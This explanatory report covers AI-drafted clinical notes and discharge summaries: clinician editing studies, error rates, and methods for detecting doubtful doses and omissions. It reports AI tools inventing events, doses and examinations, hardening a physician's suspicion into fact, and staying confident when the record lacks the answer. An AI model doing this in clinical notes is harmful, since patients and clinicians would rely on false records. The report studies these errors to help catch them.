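In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, NYU researchers had ten residents edit hospital courses for 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Every stay had two hospital courses, one from an AI tool and one from the physicians who had treated the patient. The residents had ten minutes to read a patient's record and then three minutes to improve each hospital course, without knowing who or what had written it.

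The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight attending physicians, who are fully trained and supervise residents, then compared the edited versions, also without knowing whether AI or a physician had written the original. They found the AI versions more complete but more likely to contain confabulations.

| Which edited version had fewer confabulations? | Comparisons (of 200) |
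|---|---|
| No difference | 129 |
| Physicians' version | 52 |
| AI version | 19 |

In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favored the physicians' version, the attending physicians called the difference slight. They attributed many of the AI confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

The NYU team suggests that AI drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to leave more errors in their notes. William Small, the lead author, told Becker's Hospital Review that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct" (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*). The study doesn't establish that effect, because the attending physicians rated only the edited versions. The AI drafts may have started with more confabulations, and the residents may have removed just as large a share of them.

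Trust in AI does not easily explain the result either, because the residents were not told which drafts it had written, though they may have guessed from the style. A draft that looked complete may also have seemed to need less work, whoever wrote it. The residents had only three minutes, and those filling gaps in a physician's draft had to reread the events of the stay, while those polishing an AI draft could leave its account of the stay unchanged.

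These errors are partly due to the tool's old design. GPT-3.5 summarized the notes, GPT-4 combined those summaries into daily ones, and the tool wrote the hospital course from the result. According to the NYU team, summarizing summaries often put events in the wrong order, and newer models can read enough text at once to avoid this. Even with a newer model, though, the resident would still have only three minutes to review the draft.

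### What an unedited note means

At UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues collected physicians' ratings of AI drafts and data on how much they edited them. In the pilot, which ran in July and August 2024, 31 volunteers used an ambient scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The team asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days, but most rated fewer. In total, they rated 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

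Besides the omissions in 18% of drafts, physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion was something people said during the visit that the scribe misattributed or shouldn't have put in the note. Physicians also reported biased language in four drafts. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and 119 of the 142 errors scored between 1 and 3.

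Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that scored 4 or 5, meaning a risk of serious harm. One of these drafts had the wrong medication dose in the plan. Another had a patient with ankle pain starting aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. A third incorrectly had the patient continuing the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. One draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

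The physicians noticed these errors, which is some evidence that they can find serious mistakes in notes from their own visits. However, the rating form had questions specifically about omissions and hallucinations, so they may have read more carefully than usual. Nobody compared the drafts with a recording, so we can't tell from the pilot what the physicians missed.

The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. In the median note, physicians changed 9.0% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Physicians may have read all 143 carefully and accepted them as good drafts, since they reported no problem in 242 of the 356 rated drafts (68%), a much larger share than went unedited.

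Taylor and colleagues report no separate ratings for the 143 unedited notes, so the number with serious errors is unknown. If serious errors were as common in these notes as in the rated drafts, about eight notes would have entered the record with a serious error. If physicians left the notes unedited because they had checked them and found them correct, the number would be close to zero.

Heavy editing is just as ambiguous. Physicians edited 85% of the notes but reported problems in only 32% of the drafts they rated, so many edits probably didn't correct errors. Otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% for family physicians, but rated their drafts at least as highly. The otolaryngology samples are small, with 21 edited notes and 26 rated drafts, but the difference in editing seems to reflect how specialists want their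 notes written more than errors in the drafts.

Clinicians also vary widely in how much they edit. In the UC Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how much they altered the vocabulary of their drafts. Only four accepted drafts almost unchanged, while 28 made very large changes, and specialty did not explain the difference. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of the 141 who used a scribe said they corrected nearly all of its documentation, and 16% said they corrected 10% or less. Those who corrected little may have better drafts, lower standards or less time.

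### What clinicians change, doses included

The content of the edits is more informative than the amount of editing. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes from 73 clinicians at UC Irvine. Two commercial AI scribes drafted the notes between September 2024 and August 2025. The researchers divided the changes into 713 units, each made up of the sentences around an edit, and gave each unit one or more labels for what had been altered.

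| What the edit changed | Share of edit units |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Certainty of the wording | 4.1% |

Clinicians do edit the parts of the note where errors are dangerous. Most medication edits added or corrected a dose, a frequency, a route or an instruction for taking the drug. In one example, "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). Clinicians also corrected drug names and removed drugs unrelated to the current plan.

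The team did not check whether the drafts were wrong or the edits right, and every note in the sample had at least one edit. The 27.3% is therefore a share of edits. It does not measure how many wrong doses clinicians caught, and a wrong dose that everyone overlooked would not appear in the data. The Keppra draft also looked obviously wrong, because epilepsy tablets are not measured in pumps. A plausible wrong dose, like the half dose of paracetamol in the scribe audit, is harder to notice.

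Clinicians rarely edited how certain a draft sounded, but when they did, they tended to make it less certain. They changed "due to" to "likely due to", and described conditions as under evaluation when the draft had presented them as established. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) also found that clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it when they replaced text in AI drafts. So clinicians seem to notice when a draft leaves out a clinical doubt.

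Clinicians sometimes edit a draft to add information the model didn't have. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, used AI models to analyze edits to notes from 30,000 encounters from a commercial scribe. Several of them work or interned at the scribe vendor Abridge. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no support in the model's inputs. A clinician might have added a recent lab result, for example, or something learned from a colleague. This finding counts against the strongest version of the complacency account, since these clinicians were thinking about what the draft lacked. Because such additions don't necessarily correct a mistake by the model, edits are also a poor measure of its error rate.

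*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians often edit drafts extensively or use the scribe only for sections they consider reliable. Clinicians whose notes involve complex reasoning, or face more scrutiny from billing staff and lawyers, described spending more effort on corrections. Using the scribe only for some sections is sensible if the clinician is right about which ones are reliable.

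### Does checking work, and does it last?

The best evidence that review can remove most errors comes from speech recognition software, which typed out physicians' dictated notes before language models wrote notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures appear to be the share of notes with at least one such error.

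That large improvement may not carry over to AI drafts. A physician who dictates a note has already composed it and can compare the text with what they meant to say. Speech recognition errors are often nonsense in context, like "plant care" in place of a stomach drug at the Amsterdam clinic, but a language model can turn a misheard word into a sensible sentence. Professional transcriptionists also corrected a lot of dictated text before physicians saw it, so physicians may not be responsible for all of the improvement. O'Kane and colleagues add that serious errors persist even in simulated tests of newer scribes, and that omissions may be the hardest to identify.

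If clinicians become complacent with experience, we would expect them to edit less over time. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish health care provider between April 2024 and October 2025. Among notes with edits, the median editing time was 84.0 seconds in a clinician's first two months and 84.5 seconds after that. Over the whole period it was 93 seconds.

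The share of notes with no recorded edit also barely changed, from 42.4% early on to 41.2% later. The study's overall counts give a somewhat lower figure, 37%. As at UC Davis, these notes are hard to interpret. Follow-up with users showed that some clinicians accepted the draft as it was, some moved it into the patient's record and edited it there, and others discarded it and started again. The researchers could not tell how common each pattern was.

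So these clinicians showed no sign of giving up editing. They may still have become complacent, because a clinician could spend the same 84 seconds on style while checking fewer facts. Attention might also have slipped within the first weeks, or during the roughly five hours of training before them. The timing covered only the period from the first edit to the last, so it left out any reading before the first change. Some of the authors have ties to the company that makes the scribe, though the researcher who ran the statistics does not.

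Clinicians in Sweden spent a median of 93 seconds on a draft, but the average was 226 seconds, or nearly four minutes, because some notes took far longer. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, according to O'Kane and colleagues. The Swedish average overstates editing time because it includes notes that clinicians left open while they did something else. Nobody can say how much time would have been enough without knowing which errors were in the drafts.

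### After the note is signed

Once a physician signs a note, other people and systems rely on it. Sorin and Klang list some of the ways an error can then spread: another clinician copies the text into a later note, a referral summarizes it, or someone uses it to assign a billing code. The next medication list may repeat a wrong dose, and if the note leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. Sorin and Klang's article is an argument without data on how often this happens, but copying and pasting spread errors through electronic records long before AI drafts.

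MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* relates one patient's account of errors in an AI-written note that led to extra scrutiny of the record when the patient applied for short-term disability and medical leave. By then, other clinicians had copied the wrong information into their own notes. One anecdote can't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates why a correction in the original note may come too late.

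AI tools can pass errors along as well. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-written content to old hospital records and had language models summarize them. Some of the additions were possible diagnoses meant to be unsupported by the record. In the portion a clinician checked, ten of these diagnoses appeared in the later summaries, all still described as possible. The clinician thought only 14 of the 24 additions were unsupported, so some of the ten may have been reasonable. The experiment used synthetic notes and only one round of copying, while real records can go through many.

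Suppose the invented patient's physician overlooks the apixaban line and signs the note with 2.5 mg twice daily, without deciding whether the patient should go back to 5 mg. Her pharmacy dispenses 2.5 mg, and her primary care physician's list shows the same dose. At her next admission, staff record it as the dose she takes at home. An AI system drafting the discharge summary for that stay would then find 2.5 mg in several places in the source record, and no sign that the physician had never decided on the dose.

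## How can a system tell that a dose or other statement is doubtful?

Comparing a drafted statement with the source record is the most useful way to test it. Checking the model's own uncertainty adds some information but misses many errors. Neither method helps much when the record is wrong. Neither is likely to flag the invented patient's lower apixaban dose unless the system also checks whether the reason for it still applies.

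A statement can be doubtful because the audio was unclear, two sources conflict, the statement has no source, the model inferred it, or the source is implausible. These need different checks, and a statement can pass one check and still be wrong for another reason.

### Unclear audio

When an ambient scribe transcribes a visit, speech recognition software can score how likely each word is to be right. A low score on a drug name or a number is a good reason to flag the line. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) says doses deserve the most attention, because software that only hears a conversation cannot see the package or the quantity.

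However, the confidence score has to stay attached to the dose. A language model that receives only plain text can't distinguish a clearly spoken "fifteen" from a mumbled one, and an average score for the whole recording hides the mumbled word. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) found a similar problem in software that reads prescriptions from images. The software averaged its confidence over all the characters on a page, so one garbled drug line barely lowered the score. In 15 images the software found no prescription line, yet 11 of them passed the confidence threshold.

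Some transcription errors also look like ordinary speech. *Beyond WER* (2026) compared transcripts of the same clinical dialogues with and without added noise. In one example, the patient complained of an aching ankle, and the noisy version added a question about blood in the stool and the sentence "I take Metformin." In an example from *WER is Unaware* (2025), a patient described an eye as "not painful, just a bit gritty", and the transcript had only "painful".

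Checking the note against the transcript would miss both errors. Comparing the note with the patient's medication list could reveal the metformin error, but only the audio or the clinician's memory could restore the missing "not".

### Sources that conflict

The source record sometimes contains two versions of the same fact, and in a conversation the second may be a correction. Fox and colleagues found a consultation in which the clinician explicitly withdrew a treatment, but two of the scribes recorded it as delivered. A check that looks for any supporting sentence would find one in that transcript, because the clinician mentioned the treatment before withdrawing it. The check also has to cover what people said afterwards.

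The free-text notes in a hospital record can also conflict with its structured tables, which hold prescriptions, test results and vital signs in separate fields. To compare the two, a system has to turn a sentence into a database search. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels. The paper's system searches the patient's medication table, finds nitroprusside, and checks in a separate store of medical knowledge that nitroprusside is a vasodilator.

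*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test built from 105 hospital notes. Annotators compared 8,042 items in the notes with the tables in the electronic health record. Many items required interpretation, such as whether a series of measurements fitted the trend described in a note. The tables did not support 42% of the items in discharge summaries, compared with 16% in physicians' daily notes. Many of these mismatches may be harmless gaps in the tables, so a system that flagged all of them would make the serious ones hard to find.

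The team's best system used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It found and correctly classified 77% of the discharge summary items under lenient scoring and 69% under strict scoring. With MedGemma 27B, a smaller model specialized for medicine, the lenient score was 49%. The most common error with every model was stopping the search before collecting enough evidence. For the invented patient, a search that stopped at the latest apixaban order would find 2.5 mg and miss her home dose.

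The system also ignores past events and future plans because the tables typically cover only the current stay. This filter made the results more precise, but it would probably exclude a discharge dose, which is a future plan. A tool for discharge summaries needs a check designed for planned doses.

### A dose check, step by step

A dose check can combine these comparisons with the drug's dosing rules.

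1. Extract the drug, dose, unit, route and frequency from the draft, and do the same for every mention of the drug in the record. Store the date of each mention and whether it is a home medicine, a hospital order or a discharge instruction. If the draft lacks one of the fields, flag the line at once.
2. Match the mentions that refer to the same drug, including brand names and misspellings. In the prescription study, strict matching rejected the correct name nitrofurantoin because the scanned text had "Nitrofurantonin". Looser matching recovered some correct names but let through one more garbled one. A list of real drug names might help separate the two, but the study did not test one.
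3. Compare each field with the orders, earlier notes and medication list in date order. A score for overall similarity is not enough, because "once daily" and "twice daily" differ by one word and the second doubles the day's dose.
4. Test the dose against the patient's current kidney function, age and weight, using the drug's label or the hospital's own dosing rules.
5. Report any conflict with the values behind it, and leave the choice of dose to the physician.

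Suppose the draft for the invented patient lists apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the draft match the latest hospital order? | Yes |
| Does it match the home medication list? | No, she took 5 mg twice daily |
| Does the record explain the difference? | Yes, her creatinine was 1.6 mg/dL on day 3 |
| Does that reason still hold at discharge? | No, her creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL |
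| Did anyone record a decision about the discharge dose? | No |

A system that ran only the first check would pass the line. One that ran the first three would find a difference with a good explanation and might also pass the line. The last two results make the dose doubtful. The system should report both, with the two creatinine values and the label's criteria. It should not change the draft to 5 mg, since nobody decided on that dose either.

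The fourth step depends on accurate inputs. If the system used the creatinine from day 3, it would find 2.5 mg correct. If the record had her weight as 61 kg instead of 58 kg, she would have met only one of the label's criteria on day 3, and the original reduction would look like a mistake. The system also needs to account for units, because some hospitals report creatinine in micromoles per liter, and the label's limit of 1.5 mg/dL is about 133 in that unit. Finally, it needs to know why she takes apixaban, because these criteria apply to nonvalvular atrial fibrillation and not to every use of the drug.

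For many drugs the right dose depends on the patient's response, so no short rule can determine it. A physician may also depart from the label on purpose. The check can then show only that the dose is unusual and that the record gives no reason for it. Kwon and colleagues tested comparisons between notes and tables but not dosing rules, so we cannot tell from their results how accurate the full sequence would be.

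### Statements with no source

A system can find unsupported statements by checking each statement in the draft against the patient's record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that does this in three stages. First, it splits a hospital course into sentences or into claims that each contain one fact. It then searches the record for the passages most relevant to each statement. Finally, a model compares the statement with those passages and gives it one of three labels.

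- "Supported" means the record fully backs the statement.
- "Not supported" means the record contradicts the statement or backs only part of it.
- "Not addressed" means the record does not mention it.

For each of 100 patients, the team tested VeriFact on two hospital courses, one written by a physician and one by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority label counted as correct, with further review where all three disagreed. In the preprint, VeriFact's best setup matched the correct label on 92.7% of sentences from the AI-written versions. According to Fox and colleagues, the best setup reached 93.2% in the later NEJM AI paper. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset, which has 13,070 statements and also includes results from newer checking models, such as Qwen 3 and Gemma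 3.

In the preprint, clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the AI-written sentences. VeriFact's higher figure does not show that it was better than a clinician, because it measures agreement with the clinicians' majority vote. A majority vote is easier to agree with than another individual because it removes one person's mistakes. For the simpler claims, the figures were almost equal, at 88.8% for VeriFact and 88.5% for the clinicians.

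Agreement is also a poor measure of the detection rate, because most statements in an AI-written hospital course are supported. In one example, VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 statements as supported. If those labels were right, a checker that approved every statement would have been right 90% of the time while missing every unsupported one.

Clinicians often disagree about which statements lack support. When three clinicians judged claims in AI-written hospital courses, their agreement fell to 34% on claims that at least one of them marked "not supported". The drop is partly due to the calculation, which excludes every claim that all three accepted. Even so, physicians will probably reject some flags that other physicians would consider correct.

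How the system splits the text into claims also matters. In the hallucination "apixaban 5 mg twice daily, resumed after kidney function recovered", the patient's home medication list supports the dose and her blood tests support the recovery, but "resumed" has no source. A checker that gave the whole line one label might miss the false part because the other two are true. Splitting can also introduce errors. VeriFact once turned a sentence about several tests into the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show.

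VeriFact did best when it retrieved 50 passages per statement, the most tested, and searched the patient's whole record rather than only the current stay. But a search of the whole record can find support for an old dose as easily as for the current one, so the checking model has to take dates into account. Chung and colleagues found that changing how the prompt presented the dates and order of the passages made little difference to their checking model, which suggests it might miss that a dose changed on day 3.

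A note can also include a detail that came up in the consultation but misrepresent how the clinician learned it. In one of the telephone consultations in Fox and colleagues' audit, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. A checker that looked only for a mention of the rash would have missed the error, because the rash had been mentioned. It would also need to check whether anyone had examined the patient.

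The check works best before the physician edits the draft, because edits often add facts missing from the record. On hospital courses that physicians wrote themselves, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on only about 79% of statements, even when the team merged the two negative labels. Chung and colleagues expect agreement to fall toward that level as a physician edits an AI draft.

### Inferences and the model's own uncertainty

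An inference is harder to catch than a pure invention because parts of it are true. One AI-written hospital course in the VeriFact study stated that a patient was "intubated due to worsening septic shock". The patient had septic shock and received a breathing tube, but the model had added the causal link. According to the nursing notes, the tube was placed for a procedure. VeriFact detected the error because the record contained this different reason. If the notes had given no reason, the checking model might have accepted the explanation as plausible.

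Models also turn a physician's suspicion into a fact. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents in which annotators had marked how certain each diagnostic statement was. When the models summarized or revised the documents without special instructions, they preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time. Of the statements they kept, they rewrote about two in five as definite. A checker therefore has to compare certainty as well as content. Gemini 2.5 Flash could reliably tell broad categories of certainty apart but struggled to distinguish "probable" from "possible", so it may miss small shifts.

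A system can also have the model write the same passage many times and look for disagreement. If the model has a firm basis for a statement, the versions should agree, while a guess may change from one version to the next. The usual measure of disagreement is semantic entropy. *HalluScan* (2026) explains that this method groups answers by meaning, so that two wordings of one fact don't count as a disagreement, and then calculates H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

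*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies this to single claims, sorting 25 versions by whether each one supports, contradicts or does not settle the claim. Suppose 20 of 25 drafts list apixaban 2.5 mg and five list 5 mg. The entropy for the claim "2.5 mg twice daily" would be 0.50, on a scale from 0 to about 1.10. If all 25 drafts copied the last order, the entropy would be 0, and the method would give no reason for doubt. The entropy would also be 0 if all 25 contradicted the claim, so a system has to check whether the drafts support or contradict the claim as well as how much they agree.

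Agreement between versions shows what a model tends to write, which may not be true. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a patient with only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia should all remain possible, but if one of them appeared more often in the training data, the model may keep writing that one. There seem to be no published results for repeated sampling on discharge summaries or visit notes, so its detection rate there is unknown.

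A signal that takes less computation is the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, another 2024 model. The model read CT reports and graded the narrowing of each heart artery on a six-step scale. The researchers measured the gap in probability between the model's two most likely tokens at the point where it was least certain. A small gap meant that another answer was almost as likely.

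The model misread 110 of 1,077 arteries, usually by one step. Of those errors, 69 fell in the less certain half of its readings. A reviewer who checked only that half would have checked 538 readings and still missed 41 errors. The gap was more useful when combined with facts about the patient's disease, and it was a better guide than the confidence score the model gave when asked.

Where a system measures token probability also matters. In an example from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, a model gave a low probability to "Ant", the first token of a wrong diagnosis, but high probabilities to the rest of the long medical term. The average was 0.754, which hid the doubt about the first token. For a dose, the system should check the probability of the number itself, not the average for the sentence.

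Asking the model how sure it is works better with newer models, but it fails in the situation that matters most here, when the model should say that it can't determine the answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, answered 82.8% correctly and reported an average confidence of 80.9%, so its confidence nearly matched its accuracy. The researchers then replaced the correct answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69.1%. The older GPT-4o chose it 38.2% of the time, but with higher confidence.

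The apixaban line poses a similar problem, because the record doesn't contain the answer. In a separate part of the study, warning the models that information might be missing hardly changed their confidence. Those models were answering exam questions with fixed options. A model writing a note may do better, because it can mark a gap in its own words. Still, a high confidence score would be a poor reason to leave the apixaban line unflagged.

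### When the record is wrong

All of these checks rely on the source record in some way. VeriFact treats the statements it extracts from a patient's record as facts because, as Chung and colleagues write, "they represent known truths about the patient". This assumption is sensible for finding hallucinations, but it means that VeriFact will label a wrong dose "supported" if the dose was copied from the record.

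The model's uncertainty doesn't fill this gap. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues also compared the CT findings with a later and more reliable test, in which a cardiologist injects dye through a catheter to see the arteries. The two tests disagreed about serious narrowing in 476 of 1,641 arteries. The model was uncertain about 43.7% of the arteries where the tests disagreed and 46.3% of those where they agreed, so its uncertainty gave no useful warning. Radiologists had separately read the CT reports for 42 of the disagreements, and the model had extracted the finding correctly in 38 of them. Its uncertainty was about what the reports meant, and these reports were clear.

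A model's general knowledge does not always enable it to recognize a medically implausible statement. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, led by Mahmud Omar of Mount Sinai in New York, tested this ability. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, and the models had to identify any medically incorrect or fabricated information. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted an altered note's advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms".

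*Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of prompts with discharge notes and 8.9% of those with Reddit posts. The paper attributes much of the difference to the formal clinical style. But the notes and posts contained different false claims, and some of the Reddit ones, such as one about rectal garlic, were easier to reject. A comparison that kept the claim the same is better evidence for the effect of authority. Models accepted more false statements when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. This effect could matter in hospital records, where nearly every statement has a clinician's name attached.

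The 46.1% is an average over models of very different quality. Dennstädt counts 20 models, while Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a measure of size, accepted more than 45% of false statements on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% across all the material. Current models may do better still, but a hospital would have to test its own system to find out.

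The Mount Sinai team recommends checking medical claims against outside evidence. For a dose, that evidence can be the label and the patient's latest measurements, so the dose check needs its fourth step. If the invented patient's 2.5 mg dose has spread to her later records, those records will agree with one another, but the dose will still conflict with the label if she is still 78 at her next admission, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1. Once she turns 80, she will meet two of the label's three criteria, and 2.5 mg will be the labelled dose.

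## How can a system notice what the note leaves out?

The most effective method tested so far is to list the important facts in the source record before looking at the draft, then check the draft for each one. Asking a checking model whether anything is missing works little better than chance. At a tolerable false-alarm rate, the listing method still flagged only 25% to 37% of the notes that had omissions, and its most thorough test used consultation notes, not discharge summaries.

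### Nothing to point at

The checks for doubtful statements all start from a line in the draft, but an omission leaves no line to check. Lin and colleagues point out that a system looking for omissions has no fixed set of claims to verify. It has to read the record, decide which facts belong in the summary, and check whether each one is there.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to a general weakness of language models. It cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine that gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models were good at finding inserted text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when the text had been deleted instead. AbsenceBench suggests this happens because the models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and deleted text leaves no piece to relate to. Marking each gap improved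 scores, but a system checking a clinical note can't do this because it would already have to know where the gaps are.

### How the team built 500 pairs of notes

To test whether a checking model detects omissions, researchers need notes for which they know exactly what is missing. Fox and colleagues, who also conducted the three-product census, released a set of such notes in August 2026.

The team couldn't simply use clinicians' own notes as the answer key, so it built one from the transcripts. An AI audit of 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations found at least one important discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in the UK collection, where the notes are deliberately brief, and 7.1 in the US one.

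1. A model listed the facts established in each consultation without seeing any note. As a test, the team ran this step on consultations it had written itself, and the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the writers' own lists.
2. Models checked the list and used it to correct the clinician's note, which became the intact version.
3. A model found every place where the intact note stated a chosen fact. The team then deleted the fact either everywhere or only from its main location.
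4. Two models from different companies checked that the deletion had worked and that the note still read naturally. They rejected 92 of 277 pairs.

This procedure produced 185 pairs. The team added 113 omission pairs from an earlier version of the benchmark and 202 pairs in which the flawed note had one added or altered statement. The difference in construction doesn't seem to explain the main result, because the gap between the two kinds of error was slightly wider when the team counted only the new omission pairs.

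Attempts to delete a fact completely failed in 55 of 126 cases, often because some trace of the fact remained. Almost a third of the facts in the intact notes appeared in more than one place.

### No better than a coin flip

The team tested eight designs for an ordinary checking model, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off. The designs varied in whether the prompt asked only about unsupported content or also about missing content, whether the model gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the system used one answer or combined eight.

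For each pair, the team checked whether the model rated the flawed note worse than the intact version, counting a tie as half correct. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, as would giving both notes the same rating every time.

| Error in the flawed note | Pairs ranked correctly, across eight designs |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 79% to 94% |
| Omission | 50% to 63% |

Even 63% overstates how useful the check would be, because a hospital has only the draft and no intact version to compare it with. When each note was judged alone, the best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes. The yes-or-no designs that asked about missing content flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of intact ones. A physician who received those flags would learn very little about which notes to reread.

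Results also depend on the model. When the team ran one of these designs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of intact notes. It still ranked only 68% of omission pairs correctly, compared with 96% of pairs with added or altered content. Part of the improvement may come from the model's reasoning, which users can't switch off completely.

Physicians may not share this weakness. In the experiment with planted errors in patient messages, they caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors. Both rates are poor, and the task was different.

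### Rewording, voting and prompt optimization

Asking about missing content, using a score, and combining eight answers each improved the ranking of omission pairs by only about four or five points on average. On single notes, these changes mostly raised or lowered the detection and false alarm rates together.

Fox and colleagues also edited the prompt of a checking model that their company, Composo, uses in production. The original prompt included an instruction that omissions were not errors. Deleting it didn't help. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without changing the false-alarm rate of 12.1%. This worked better than the other wording changes, but with the revised prompt the model still ranked only 56% of omission pairs correctly.

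The team then tried automatic prompt optimization with a method called GEPA, in which one model revises another's prompt based on its mistakes. In the main experiment, the best rewrite of an ordinary checking prompt gained 7.3 points on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 consultations withheld from the optimizer, it gained only 0.4 points, far less than the normal variation between runs. A hospital that tuned a prompt on a few dozen of its own notes could easily mistake a gain on those notes for real improvement.

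### List the facts, then check each one

The method that worked replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with many narrow ones. The fuller version has five steps.

1. Claude Opus 5 lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so a gap in the note can't cause a gap in the list.
2. GPT-5.5 removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
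3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and decides whether it contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. It doesn't see the grades.
4. GPT-5.5 looks again for any fact marked absent and can restore it only by quoting the words in the note that express it.
5. The system flags the note if a critical fact is still absent.

This version flagged 72 of 293 notes with an omission (24.6%) and 3 of 112 intact notes (2.7%). It flagged 39.7% of the notes that were missing a critical fact.

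The last step makes a large difference. A system could instead calculate the share of listed facts that the note contains, but one missing fact among 38 barely changes that share. Intact notes contained an average of 95.3% of the facts, and flawed notes 92.9%. On a smaller set of pairs, flagging notes whose share fell below a cutoff caught 7.6% of the flawed notes. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6%, using the same answers and at the same false-alarm rate.

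The other version puts the procedure in a single prompt, which came from an early GEPA run. The optimizer had added an instruction to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The prompt did badly at first because reasoning was switched off, which left the model no room to write the list. With reasoning on, it flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of intact notes. When the omitted fact was critical, it flagged 58.9%.

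The single prompt costs about 5 cents per run and the five-step version about 45 cents per note, but the 36.9% figure comes from a majority vote over three runs, so the difference in cost is smaller than it appears. The five-step version identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In the single-prompt version, a flag means only that the note scored below 10 out of 10. The prompt also includes an instruction to list what is missing, but the team based its flags on the score alone. A physician can check for a clindamycin allergy in seconds, but has to search the whole record if told only that the note is incomplete.

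Most of the improvement seems to come from giving a separate answer for each fact. An ordinary checking model that was given the list but still asked for one overall score ranked 63% of omission pairs correctly, up from 57%. A simpler version of the five-step method, which gave a separate answer for each fact, reached 79%.

The five-step version can miss invented statements because they don't make any fact on its list absent. It correctly ranked only 66% of pairs with added or altered content, compared with 98% for the single prompt, which looks for both omissions and unsupported statements. A hospital using the five-step version would also need a check for unsupported statements.

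### Is the test circular?

The benchmark and the five-step method both begin by listing facts from a transcript, so the method might do well only because it resembles the test. The method also uses the same models as the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 listed the facts for both, and GPT-5.5 helped verify the pairs.

Fox and colleagues reply that a separate fact-by-fact method, with its own prompts and a different model making the list, ranked the same omission pairs about as well. They also point out that the model recovered 646 of 650 facts from their own consultations. Finally, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the five-step method and the best ordinary checker disagreed. Without knowing which result came from which method, the physician agreed with the five-step method on all ten.

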